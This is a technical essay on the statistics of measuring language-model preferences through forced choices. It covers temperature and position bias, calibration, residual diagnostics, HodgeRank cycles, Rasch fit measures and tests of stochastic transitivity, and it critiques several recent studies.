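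Buchanan and Foster prove that this way of choosing tokens is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as scores and the temperature as the size of the noise. So someone who sees only the answers and doesn't know the temperature can't separate the size of the utility gaps from the size of the noise. Even at the same temperature, a one-point rise in their utility index moved the log-odds by 1.482 in Gemma 4 (31B) and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B). Utility gaps fitted to two models are therefore in different units.

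Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between the scores at different temperatures, but these can't show whether the gaps between scores stayed the same size, because two sets of scores correlate perfectly even if one is double the other. Their measure of average confidence also depends on temperature. If each order of the options is scored separately, it approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

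Comparing scores across deployment contexts raises a similar problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* avoids standardizing the scores within each context, because this would re-centre each set on its own mean and could hide real changes. Fixing "no change" at zero gives every context the same zero point but not the same unit. If a context makes the answers noisier, the gaps between scores shrink, even if the model's ranking of the options stays the same.

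### Even splits that depend on the order

When a researcher averages over both orders of a pair, a model that always picks the first outcome looks the same as one that answers at random. A fit that predicts one half for that pair then seems perfectly calibrated, even though the model picks a given outcome every time it comes first and never when it comes second.

The within-order spread check calculates how often the model picks a given option in each order, then takes the difference. With ten answers per order, an indifferent model answering at random shows an average difference of about 0.18, while a model that always says "A" shows a difference of 1. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus and Claude Haiku eight choices with no right answer, such as a café name or a colour pairing. Opus scored only 0.03 for extremity, which suggests indifference. But without a separate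 position check, the researchers could not tell indifference from always picking the option in the same position.

Locked positions are common enough to matter. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, position decided the choice on between 8 and 84 per cent of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40 per cent. In 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text was chosen significantly more or less often when it came first.

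A researcher who has only the pooled answers can look for an effect of option order by checking for too many exact ties. In the education study, GPT-5.1 gave ten answers per pair, and these varied on 2,690 pairs. If order had no effect and the answers were independent, at most about a quarter of these pairs, or 660, should have split five to five, but 1,018 did. The excess suggests that order decided the answers on at least a few hundred pairs.

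Averaging the two orders also shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With the earlier bonus of 2 for being listed first, a true gap of 4 becomes 2.7 and a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. They take the log-odds of "A" over "B" in each order and halve the difference. With a gap of 4 and a bonus of 2, the log-odds are 6 and −2, which gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4. This method needs finite log-odds, so it doesn't work on sampled answers that are unanimous in one order.

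### Reading probabilities from the model

A researcher can read the logits of "A" and "B" from an open-weight model, so one run gives the exact choice probability. She can distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999 without asking the question thousands of times. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven open-weight models. For five commercial models, including GPT-4o, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

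Any two logits from a single prompt can serve as two utilities, so token choice within one prompt always fits a random utility model, and the fit can't be evidence of stable preferences. That evidence has to come from comparing logits across prompts, which Buchanan and Foster did with six tests on choices between financial assets. All twelve models scored 1.000 for preferring an asset with a higher return and lower risk, and for responding smoothly to gradual changes. The completeness test measured how much probability each model put on the permitted answers. Most models put all or nearly all of it there, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter on other tokens.

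The table shows three of the tests for six models. Reflexivity requires the model to split its choices evenly when the two options are the same asset. Transitivity is the share of triads whose answers fit one ranking, counting only triads where the first two answers imply the third. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two assets to stay the same when a third, clearly worse asset joins the list. A perfect score on each test is 1.

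| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

The less popular letter's average share of answers is half the reflexivity score. When both options were identical, GPT-4o therefore gave the more popular letter more than 99 per cent of the time on average.

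The independence scores are the most relevant to utility gaps. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds between two outcomes depend only on those outcomes' scores, so adding a third option shouldn't change the odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an 80 per cent preference into a 98 per cent preference. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to added options are closely related, but Ministral 3 did badly on position and fairly well on added options.

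Their utility formula, which has one parameter for scale and one for risk aversion, explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variance in the open-weight models' logit gaps on pairs of assets selected to vary widely in return and risk. On pairs drawn at random, it explained only 48 to 71 per cent, although the models still ranked assets almost without cycles.

These results are for single-token answers. The estimated position effect persisted when four of the models wrote out their reasoning first. It rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and reversed direction in Qwen 3 (8B). The scale of the utilities also rose, by a factor of nearly five in Llama 3.1 (8B), so gaps measured with and without reasoning are not comparable.

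### When models state their own probabilities

A researcher can also ask a model to write down a probability for each option. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 airports, and asked for the probability of each as a destination. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times. They used written probabilities because reading logits or sampling individual choices was not feasible at that scale.

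The most likely destinations settled quickly. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, mostly with Llama 3.3 (70B), 36 of 74 pairs of responses to the same prompt had identical top fives. The less likely destinations varied more. After the first five responses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was about 0.06 within the top five and 0.12 to 0.13 among the rest. Huang and colleagues point out that part of this difference is expected, because rescaling small probabilities magnifies their fluctuations.

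These results concern destinations, not pairs of outcomes, and the models ran at a low temperature of 0.2. But the pattern matters for utility scores because the size of a large gap between them depends on how often the model makes the unlikely choice. Even when a model's favourites are stable, estimates of whether it makes that choice once in 20 answers or once in 200 can be unreliable.

The distributions also depended on the model's size. The divergence between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters was 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 for changes to the traveller or the airport. The 70 and 405 billion versions agreed on the most likely destination only 30 per cent of the time.

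### Why exchange rates need calibrated probabilities

A ranking can be correct even if the fitted model exaggerates every probability. Claims about the size of utility differences require much more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which proposes training language models on how much people would pay for better answers, explains that a utility difference of 5 has to be worth exactly five differences of 1. Forced choices don't include prices, so the fitted model infers the size of the differences from how often the answers vary. If the predicted probabilities are wrong, those sizes have no basis.

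Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates between lives from such distances. For each group, they fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, N, and then find the numbers at which two groups' utilities are equal. They conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Errors distort an exchange rate if they change large and small utility gaps by different factors. The wrong temperature or a uniformly overconfident fit doesn't distort it, because either one multiplies every utility by the same constant. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises the utility by 4, and that saving people in country Y rather than the same number in country X raises it by 1. One life in Y is then worth 10^(1/4), or 1.8, lives in X. A gap of 4 means that the model picks the larger number 98 per cent of the time, so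 its 20 answers will all agree more often than not. When they do, the fitted gap depends largely on the penalty for large scores.

| Fitted gap for ten times as many lives | Fitted gap between countries | Lives in X per life in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 |

If the outcomes involve 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, all three fits rank them in the same order and so have the same accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues drop any group whose utilities lie too far from a logarithmic curve, but all three sets of utilities in the table follow one exactly.

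Calibration is necessary to show how much more a model values one outcome than another, but it isn't sufficient. A model might pick "You receive $11" over "You receive $10" in nearly every answer, and also pick "You receive $500,000" over "You receive $10" in nearly every answer. The choice probabilities are almost the same because both comparisons are easy, so we can learn little from them about how much more the model values the larger sum. Real distances between outcomes would also have to add up, so that the distance from A to C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

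A researcher can test an exchange rate without relying on distances between utilities. If the model values one life in Japan as much as 10 in the United States, it should prefer saving one Japanese life to saving 5 American lives, but prefer saving 20 American lives to saving one Japanese life. Asking about numbers between 5 and 20, with the options presented in both orders, would narrow the range. This test uses only which outcome the model prefers, so it works even if the fitted probabilities are badly calibrated.

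## Finding the patterns the fitted model misses

When a fitted model predicts 92 per cent of held-out choices, its errors might be scattered over all 500 outcomes, or most of them might involve one badly worded outcome or one type of comparison. Accuracy and calibration curves can look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine the errors pair by pair.

### Standardized residuals

The residual for a pair is the observed choice frequency f minus the predicted probability p. Frequencies vary less near 0 and 1 than near one half, so the same residual can be ordinary for one pair and startling for another. Dividing by the standard error puts all pairs on one scale:

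z = (f − p) / √(p(1 − p)/K),

where K is the number of answers. If the prediction is right, this standardized residual averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose the fit gives the kayak a probability of 0.80 against the mug, and the model picks it in 11 of 20 answers. The residual is −0.25 and z is −2.8. If the fit gives the kayak 0.98 against a paper clip and the model picks it in 16 of 20 answers, the residual is smaller, at −0.18, but z is −5.7.

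Residuals are least biased on held-out pairs, because fitting shrinks the residuals on the pairs it uses. With 1,000 free parameters fitted to 9,000 pairs, a correct model would have an average z² of about 0.89 on those pairs instead of 1.

The researcher then puts the residuals in a matrix with a row and a column for each outcome, both sorted by fitted score. The cell in row x and column y holds the z for choosing x over y. Near-ties lie along the diagonal, and the most lopsided pairs are in the corners farthest from it. If the fit is right, the matrix looks like random noise. With 9,000 pairs, 93 per cent of the cells are empty, so it helps to average the residuals over blocks of 50 by 50 outcomes. If the pairs were chosen at random, each block off the diagonal contains about 180 of them.

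### From pattern to cause

| Pattern in the residuals | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors of both signs along one row | An ambiguous outcome | Reword the outcome and ask again |
| A block of errors between two categories | The chooser uses a different rule across categories | Fit each category separately |
| Errors that depend on the score gap | The wrong link function (the curve that turns gaps into probabilities) | Refit with another curve |
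| Errors that flip when the options swap places or the prompt changes | Position bias or a reaction to the wording | Calculate residuals separately for each order and wording |
| Errors that point the same way around a loop | Intransitive preferences | Ask about those pairs many more times |

"You receive a bat" is an ambiguous outcome. A model might read it as an animal when the alternative is a parrot and as sports equipment when the alternative is a tennis racket. The bat's row of residuals would then contain large errors of both signs. The researcher should average the squared residuals, because a Bradley–Terry fit makes each outcome's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the raw residuals in a row sum to zero on the fitted pairs. A Thurstonian model can also make the problem less visible by giving the bat a large variance, so the outcomes with the largest fitted variances are worth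 checking too.

A block of errors can arise when a model compares amounts within a category but ignores them between categories. Suppose it almost always prefers a $500,000 gift to a $10 gift, and a $500,000 donation to a $10 donation, with log-odds of 4 in each case, but picks any donation over any gift 80 per cent of the time. A least-squares fit to the log-odds predicts that it will pick the $10 donation over the $500,000 gift only 35 per cent of the time, and the $500,000 donation over the $10 gift 97 per cent of the time. Sorting by score alone would mix gifts with donations and blur this pattern, so the researcher should also sort by category, and by score within each category.

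The wrong link function produces errors that grow toward the corners of the matrix. If the chooser follows the logistic curve and the researcher fits the normal one with equal variances, the predictions for close pairs will be about right, but the strongest favourites will lose more often than predicted. At a gap where the logistic curve predicts one upset in 100 answers, the matching normal curve predicts about one in 300.

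Errors that change sign with presentation order cancel out when the researcher pools the answers. In the earlier example of position bias, the model picked x in 92 per cent of answers in one order and 18 per cent in the other, so a fit that predicts the pooled frequency of 55 per cent has a residual of zero. With ten answers in each order, calculating the residuals separately gives +2.4 and −2.4. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) handles the same problem in sport by adding a term for home advantage and comparing the fit with and without it.

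Loops are the only pattern in the table that directly contradicts a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues argue that loops can also arise when a model switches between several coherent orderings, and it takes a formal test to distinguish such switching from incoherent preferences.

### Splitting choices into an ordering part and a cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses a method called HodgeRank to measure how much of a set of comparisons a single ordering can explain. HodgeRank treats each comparison as a flow between two outcomes, such as the log-odds of choosing one over the other. It then uses least squares to give each outcome a score, so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the flows. The part of the flows that these differences leave unexplained is cyclic.

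If exchange rates are consistent, changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars returns the original sum, so the logarithms of the three rates add up to zero. Likewise, if one score per outcome explains all the log-odds exactly, the log-odds around every triad of outcomes add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues call the total around a triad its curl.

Suppose the log-odds are 2 for a over b, 2 for b over c and 1 for a over c. The curl is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. When every pair has been compared equally often, each outcome's best-fitting score is its average log-odds against all the outcomes, counting 0 against itself. The scores are (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1 for a, (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0 for b and (−1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1 for c.

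| Pair | Choice probability | Log-odds | Score difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b over c | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a over c | 73% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The residual for a over c is −1, so for c over a it is +1, and all three residuals point the same way around the loop. The sums of squares of the fitted and cyclic parts always add up to the total, here 6 + 3 = 9, so the cyclic part is a third of the total. The scores still predict every winner correctly. If the log-odds of a over c were just above 0, the cyclic share would be almost two-thirds, and accuracy would still be 100 per cent.

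A large cyclic share therefore doesn't mean that the majority answers form a cycle, although a majority cycle in a single triad always has a cyclic share above one third. The share can also be positive when the chooser has one ordering but the logistic curve is the wrong link function. For example, if true gaps of 4, 4 and 8 determine the choices, except that a coin toss decides one answer in ten, the log-odds become 2.6, 2.6 and 2.9, and the cyclic share is 8 per cent. It makes sense to check the link function before describing a cyclic part as intransitivity.

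Jiang and colleagues also use the curl to find pairs whose order is doubtful. They divide the curl of a triad by three times the fitted gap between two of its members. If the absolute value of the result is above 1, the cyclic part is larger than the gap. When they ranked six films from Netflix ratings, only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, exceeded this limit, in two triads, with values of 3.6 and 4.1. The order of those two films also depended on the method used to turn ratings into comparisons.

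Some orderings, like the five-tier chooser's, are reliable only on a coarse scale. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food lovers who nearly all prefer caviar and truffles to hamburgers and hot dogs but disagree about the order within each group. Calculating the cyclic share separately for triads of similarly ranked outcomes would reveal this.

Unanimous answers from a language model have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to smooth them, for example by adding half an answer to each side, which turns 20 to 0 into a log-odds of 3.7. She can calculate a curl for a triad only if she has asked about all three of its pairs. With 9,000 random pairs among 500 outcomes, about 7,800 of the 20.7 million triads are complete, and about 7 per cent of the sampled pairs belong to no complete triad. Some inconsistencies will therefore show up only in longer loops.

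### Fit statistics for single outcomes

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, have long had to find bad questions. They often use the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula to compare two outcomes instead of a person and a question.

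*Fit diagnosis*, from the documentation of the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, gives the two standard measures of misfit. Outfit is the average of z² over all of an item's observations. Infit weights each z² by p(1 − p), so it depends mostly on close comparisons. Both have an expected value of about 1 when the model is right.

Suppose the fitted model predicts that the language model will choose the kayak over four alternatives with probabilities 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.98, and the observed frequencies from 20 answers each are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80. The first three z² values are below 0.4 and the last is 33. Outfit is 8.5 and infit is only 1.25, so the kayak fits well except against the much weaker fourth alternative, which the language model chose in 4 of 20 answers.

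Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, calculated both measures for typical patterns of answers to 16 questions of increasing difficulty. The last column restates some of these patterns in terms of outcomes.

| Test-taker | Outfit | Infit | Equivalent for an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | Beats every lower-scored outcome and loses to every higher-scored one |
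| Does the same, but guesses the hardest question correctly | 3.8 | 1.0 | Has one upset against a far stronger outcome |
| Has special knowledge of some harder questions | 0.9 | 1.3 | Does unexpectedly well against one category |
| Alternates right and wrong answers | 4.0 | 2.3 | Wins or loses regardless of the alternative's score |

Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, considers mean-square values between 0.5 and 1.5 useful for measurement and values above 2 harmful. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) instead uses limits of 1.30 and 1.1, the second of which is recommended for samples above 1,000. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) mentions an earlier complaint that accepted ranges differ between and within studies.

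None of these limits carries over directly to forced choices, because test-takers usually answer each question once and a language model may answer 20 times. If the fit misses every probability by d, too high as often as too low, the expected outfit is

1 + (K − 1)d² / (p(1 − p)).

With one answer per pair, the expected outfit is exactly 1, so outfit can't detect such errors. For pairs with p = 0.7 and errors of ten percentage points, the expected outfit is 1.9 with 20 answers per pair and 5.7 with 100. For the same pairs, a limit of 1.5 corresponds to an error of about seven points with 20 answers and three points with 100. Solving the formula for d gives the typical size of the errors in percentage points, which researchers can compare across studies.

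A researcher who finds badly fitting outcomes should check whether her conclusions depend on them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for raters. After the researchers excluded every rater with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5, the correlation between human and language-model estimates of quality was still 0.372. If a researcher removes outcomes, she should report the accuracy before and after, because removing those that fit a single ordering badly is bound to make a single ordering look better.

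### How large a pattern must be to matter

With thousands of pairs, some residuals will be large by chance even if the fitted model is correct. Among 9,000 pairs, about 410 will have a z-score beyond 2 in either direction, and about 24 will be beyond 3. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the whole matrix at 5 per cent, the threshold for a single pair has to be about 4.5.

These figures assume that z follows a normal curve, which is wrong for lopsided pairs. If the true probability is 0.99, two upsets in 20 answers give a z of −4, but at least two upsets occur about 1.7 per cent of the time, far more often than a normal curve predicts. It is safer to simulate answers from the fitted model, refit the model to them, and see how large the largest residuals and blocks get. Loops need the same caution. In the example with log-odds of 2, 2 and 1, 20 answers per pair put the curl 2.7 standard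 errors from zero, but among 7,800 triads, about 50 would be at least that far from zero by chance.

If the residuals are too large everywhere, with no visible pattern, the answers may vary more than the binomial formula predicts. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) describes an extra parameter for this variation in citation data, where comparisons are not independent. For the matrix, the researcher can divide every z by the square root of the estimated average z² before looking for unusual pairs.

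Averages over many pairs have the opposite problem, because tiny errors can become statistically significant. In a block of 180 pairs, an average z of 0.3 is four standard errors from zero, but with 20 answers per pair that is an error of about three percentage points. An error that small rarely changes the predicted winner, though it might matter for an exchange rate. Even if the fit got every winner in the block wrong, accuracy on random pairs would fall by only two points.

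A researcher who finds a pattern by looking through the matrix needs separate data to confirm it. She can search for patterns in ten of the answers to each pair, five for each order of the options, and test what she finds on the other ten.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) combines several of these checks. GPT-5 and a smaller open model compared the responses of 20 language models to questions in eight categories. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores in each category and recorded a warning for a poor overall fit, a large standardized residual, a large cyclic part, or worse held-out predictions than a table of win rates for each pair. With GPT-5 as the judge, two categories had at least two warnings and two more had one. When the researchers discarded the sets of comparisons with the most cycles, no category had more than one warning, and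 the rankings came closer to those of a public leaderboard. Discarding those sets is reasonable if the aim is a good ranking, but in a study of coherence it would remove evidence of incoherence.

### A consistency test that asks for prices

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function can reproduce a language model's judgments about money. They gave six models a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." They asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also presented two offers with prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

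Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $380 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $220 and $360. X is then worth $80 more than it costs and Y only $20 more. Comparing the two offers, the model should answer that Y must become $60 cheaper to match X. Ford and colleagues assume only that an offer's utility is the item's value in dollars, which can be any amount, minus its price.

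Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times, giving 4,500 answers. The questions covered three areas, with three preference descriptions in each. For each of the nine combinations of area and description, Ford and colleagues found the item values that best fit the model's average answers and calculated the root mean squared error. To see how much of this error could be noise, they simulated 2,000 sets of answers from a chooser with exactly those values and the same variability as the model, refitting the values each time. They rejected consistency for a combination only if the p-value was below 0.05/9, to allow for the nine tests.

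Five models failed on all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the average listed price. Hotels look much worse partly because the fit had less freedom there, with only three item values to match 23 average answers, compared with 19 to match 38 for flights.

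Qwen passed more tests than the others but was not more consistent. For apartments, Qwen passed all three tests with an average error of $65, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed all three with an average error of $38. Qwen's answers to the same question varied more, so noise could explain a larger error. We therefore can't tell much about how inconsistent a model is from the number of tests it fails unless we also know the size of its error.

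Two local tests show where the answers conflict. The first compares a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third offer. The gap between them, measured in dollars, is similar to a curl. It was statistically significant in 6 per cent of comparisons for Qwen, the lowest rate, and 69 per cent for Claude, the highest. In a small additional test on four paths, splitting a change into 16 steps instead of two raised the average gap from 0.5–8 per cent of the price to 10–36 per cent, depending on the model.

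The second test compares the model's answer about two offers with the difference between its answers about each item alone, as in the flight example. The gap was significant in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and in 2 to 12 per cent the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

These results count against treating a model's dollar figures as readings of one utility scale. They are weaker evidence about forced choices, because the models had to produce numbers rather than choose between offers. A model could always pick the better flight and still misjudge how much better it is, and most of the gaps didn't reverse the preferred offer. The models were also estimating what a described person would pay, so the test doesn't measure the models' own preferences. Ford and colleagues tested one wording for each kind of question and had no human answers for comparison, although people also give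 different prices when the question changes. The path test is cleaner evidence that the numbers don't add up, because it uses the same kind of question throughout.

Forced choices can produce the same kind of inconsistency. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models to vote yes or no on a tax to benefit a watershed, varied the amount, and inferred how much the models would pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower price on a whole region than on the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison the researchers scored. The researchers mostly couldn't estimate a price for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000.

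## Testing one noisy ordering against several orderings

A chooser's answers can form a loop even if each answer follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a language model draws one of these rankings at random before every answer:

- kayak, mug, parrot
- mug, parrot, kayak
- parrot, kayak, mug

The kayak is above the mug in two of the three rankings, the mug is above the parrot in two, and the parrot is above the kayak in two. Over many answers, the model therefore picks the kayak over the mug, the mug over the parrot and the parrot over the kayak, each 67 per cent of the time. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. Chawla and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in language models, because these models learn from text by millions of authors with conflicting values and then from many people's ratings. They call this view a "parliament of thoughts".

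To judge that explanation, a researcher first has to know which patterns a single noisy ordering can produce.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Let P(a, b) be the probability that a chooser picks a over b, and suppose that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half. Stochastic transitivity then sets a minimum for P(a, c):

- The weak form requires P(a, c) to be at least one half.
- The moderate form requires it to be at least the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c).
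- The strong form requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

If a model picks a over b in 80 per cent of answers and b over c in 70 per cent, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick a over c in at least 50 per cent of answers. The moderate form requires at least 70 per cent, and the strong form at least 80 per cent. A model that satisfies the strong form also satisfies the other two, and one that breaks the weak form has a cycle in its majority answers.

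A random utility model satisfies the strong form if every outcome's noise is independent and comes from the same distribution. The probability of choosing one outcome over another then depends only on the gap between their scores and rises with that gap. The gap from a to c is at least as large as the gaps from a to b and from b to c, so the strong form holds. The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances both meet this condition.

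The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance, and it can break the strong form. Suppose a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2:

P(a, b) = Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.25)) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

P(b, c) = Φ(1/√(0.25 + 4)) = Φ(0.49) = 0.69

P(a, c) = Φ(2/√(0.25 + 4)) = Φ(0.97) = 0.83

The strong form requires P(a, c) to be at least 0.92, but P(a, c) falls short by 0.09. This happens because the score of c varies so much that c sometimes beats a, while a and b have so little noise that a nearly always beats b. The chooser still has one ordering, and a fitted model would predict every majority correctly. With standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10 for a, b and c, the shortfall grows to 0.42.

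The moderate form still holds, however unequal the variances are. Let d(a, b) be the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between a and b. These standard deviations behave like distances, so d(a, c) is never more than d(a, b) + d(b, c), and therefore

(μa − μc)/d(a, c) ≥ ((μa − μb) + (μb − μc))/(d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

Adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions gives a value between them, so the right-hand side is at least the smaller of (μa − μb)/d(a, b) and (μb − μc)/d(b, c). The same argument works if the noise in different outcomes is correlated. More generally, He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, show that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of the class of models in which the choice depends on the utility difference divided by some measure of distance between the options.

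Even the weak form can fail if the noise can have any shape. For example, suppose one die shows 2, 4 and 9, a second shows 1, 6 and 8, and a third shows 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Forms satisfied | A chooser that produces it |
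|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Weak, moderate, strong | Bradley–Terry with gaps of 1 |
| 92% | 69% | 83% | Weak, moderate | Thurstonian with unequal variances |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | Weak | A mixture of four rankings |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | None | An even mixture of three rankings |

### Evidence from human choices

Psychologists have debated the same question about people for decades. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered participants pairs of gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. Some chose the larger prize when the chances were close but the better chance when the difference was large, so their choices formed a cycle. He had picked these participants because they leaned that way in an earlier session.

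In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that a person whose ranking changes from moment to moment can violate the weak form without ever holding an intransitive preference. Much of the data fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) list several later studies that report cycles, and they describe the prevalence of cycles as debated.

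A mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern. Whenever a ranking puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c, so

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

This inequality holds for any mixture of strict rankings and for any random utility model, whatever its noise, as long as ties don't occur and the chooser uses the same mixture for every pair. The triad with log-odds of 2, 2 and 1 from the last section gives 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.73 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. No such mixture could produce these probabilities exactly, although the majority answers are transitive. Researchers can therefore use the inequality to test the claim that a model switches between coherent orderings.

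### How Chawla and colleagues test for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that asked people the same kind of question. Every pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

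For each model and task, they rank the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. The 50 items form 19,600 triads. In each triad, they calculate how far P(a, c) falls below the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c), counting zero if it doesn't. The strong-form deficit is the average of these values over all triads.

Noise alone produces a deficit, so the researchers need to know how large a deficit to expect from a chooser with one ordering. For example, if the true probabilities in a triad are all 0.6, 20 answers per pair might give observed frequencies of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, a shortfall of 0.20. To build a null model, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that turns the difference between two Borda counts into a choice probability. They require only that the curve never falls and equals one half when the difference is zero, rather than assuming a logistic or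 normal shape. They then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with as many answers per pair as the real data, and calculate the deficit for each set. They reject the null model if almost none of the simulated deficits is as large as the real one.

They rejected it for nearly all combinations of model and task. To check that mixing the wordings had not caused this, they repeated the test separately in each of the eight conditions formed by wording and presentation order. Every test was significant at the 5 per cent level, and most had the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations can give. They also report the excess deficit, which is the observed deficit minus the average simulated one, for 27 combinations of model and task. Taking the median of the eight conditions for each combination, the excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.092. The median combination had an excess of 0.03, so the real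 choice probabilities fell short of the strong form by about three percentage points more than noise would explain.

### What the rejection rules out

The null model satisfies the strong form, so rejecting it rules out every model in which all outcomes have the same independent noise. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models this way, and they are right that all models fitting their definition satisfy the strong form. But they also write that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the inconsistencies, and they count the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues among the models they reject. That model can break the strong form, as the counterexample shows, so the test doesn't rule it out.

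A violation of moderate stochastic transitivity would be evidence against the unequal-variance model. Chawla and colleagues report a second statistic under the label "MST", the usual abbreviation for that condition, and it is also higher than expected everywhere. But they define it as a cycle residual, the difference between the products of the probabilities around a triad in each direction, and a chooser can have a residual without violating the condition. In a Bradley–Terry model, P(a, b) × P(b, c) × P(c, a) equals the product in the opposite direction, so the residual is zero. In the counterexample, the two products are 0.105 and 0.021, so the residual is 0.084, even though the chooser satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity.

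One triad they describe does count against the unequal-variance model. When GPT-OSS 20B decided whom to sacrifice, it chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. This cycle violates even the weak form, so no model with normal noise can reproduce it. But this is one example from 19,600 triads, and their results table has no column for violations of the weak or moderate form.

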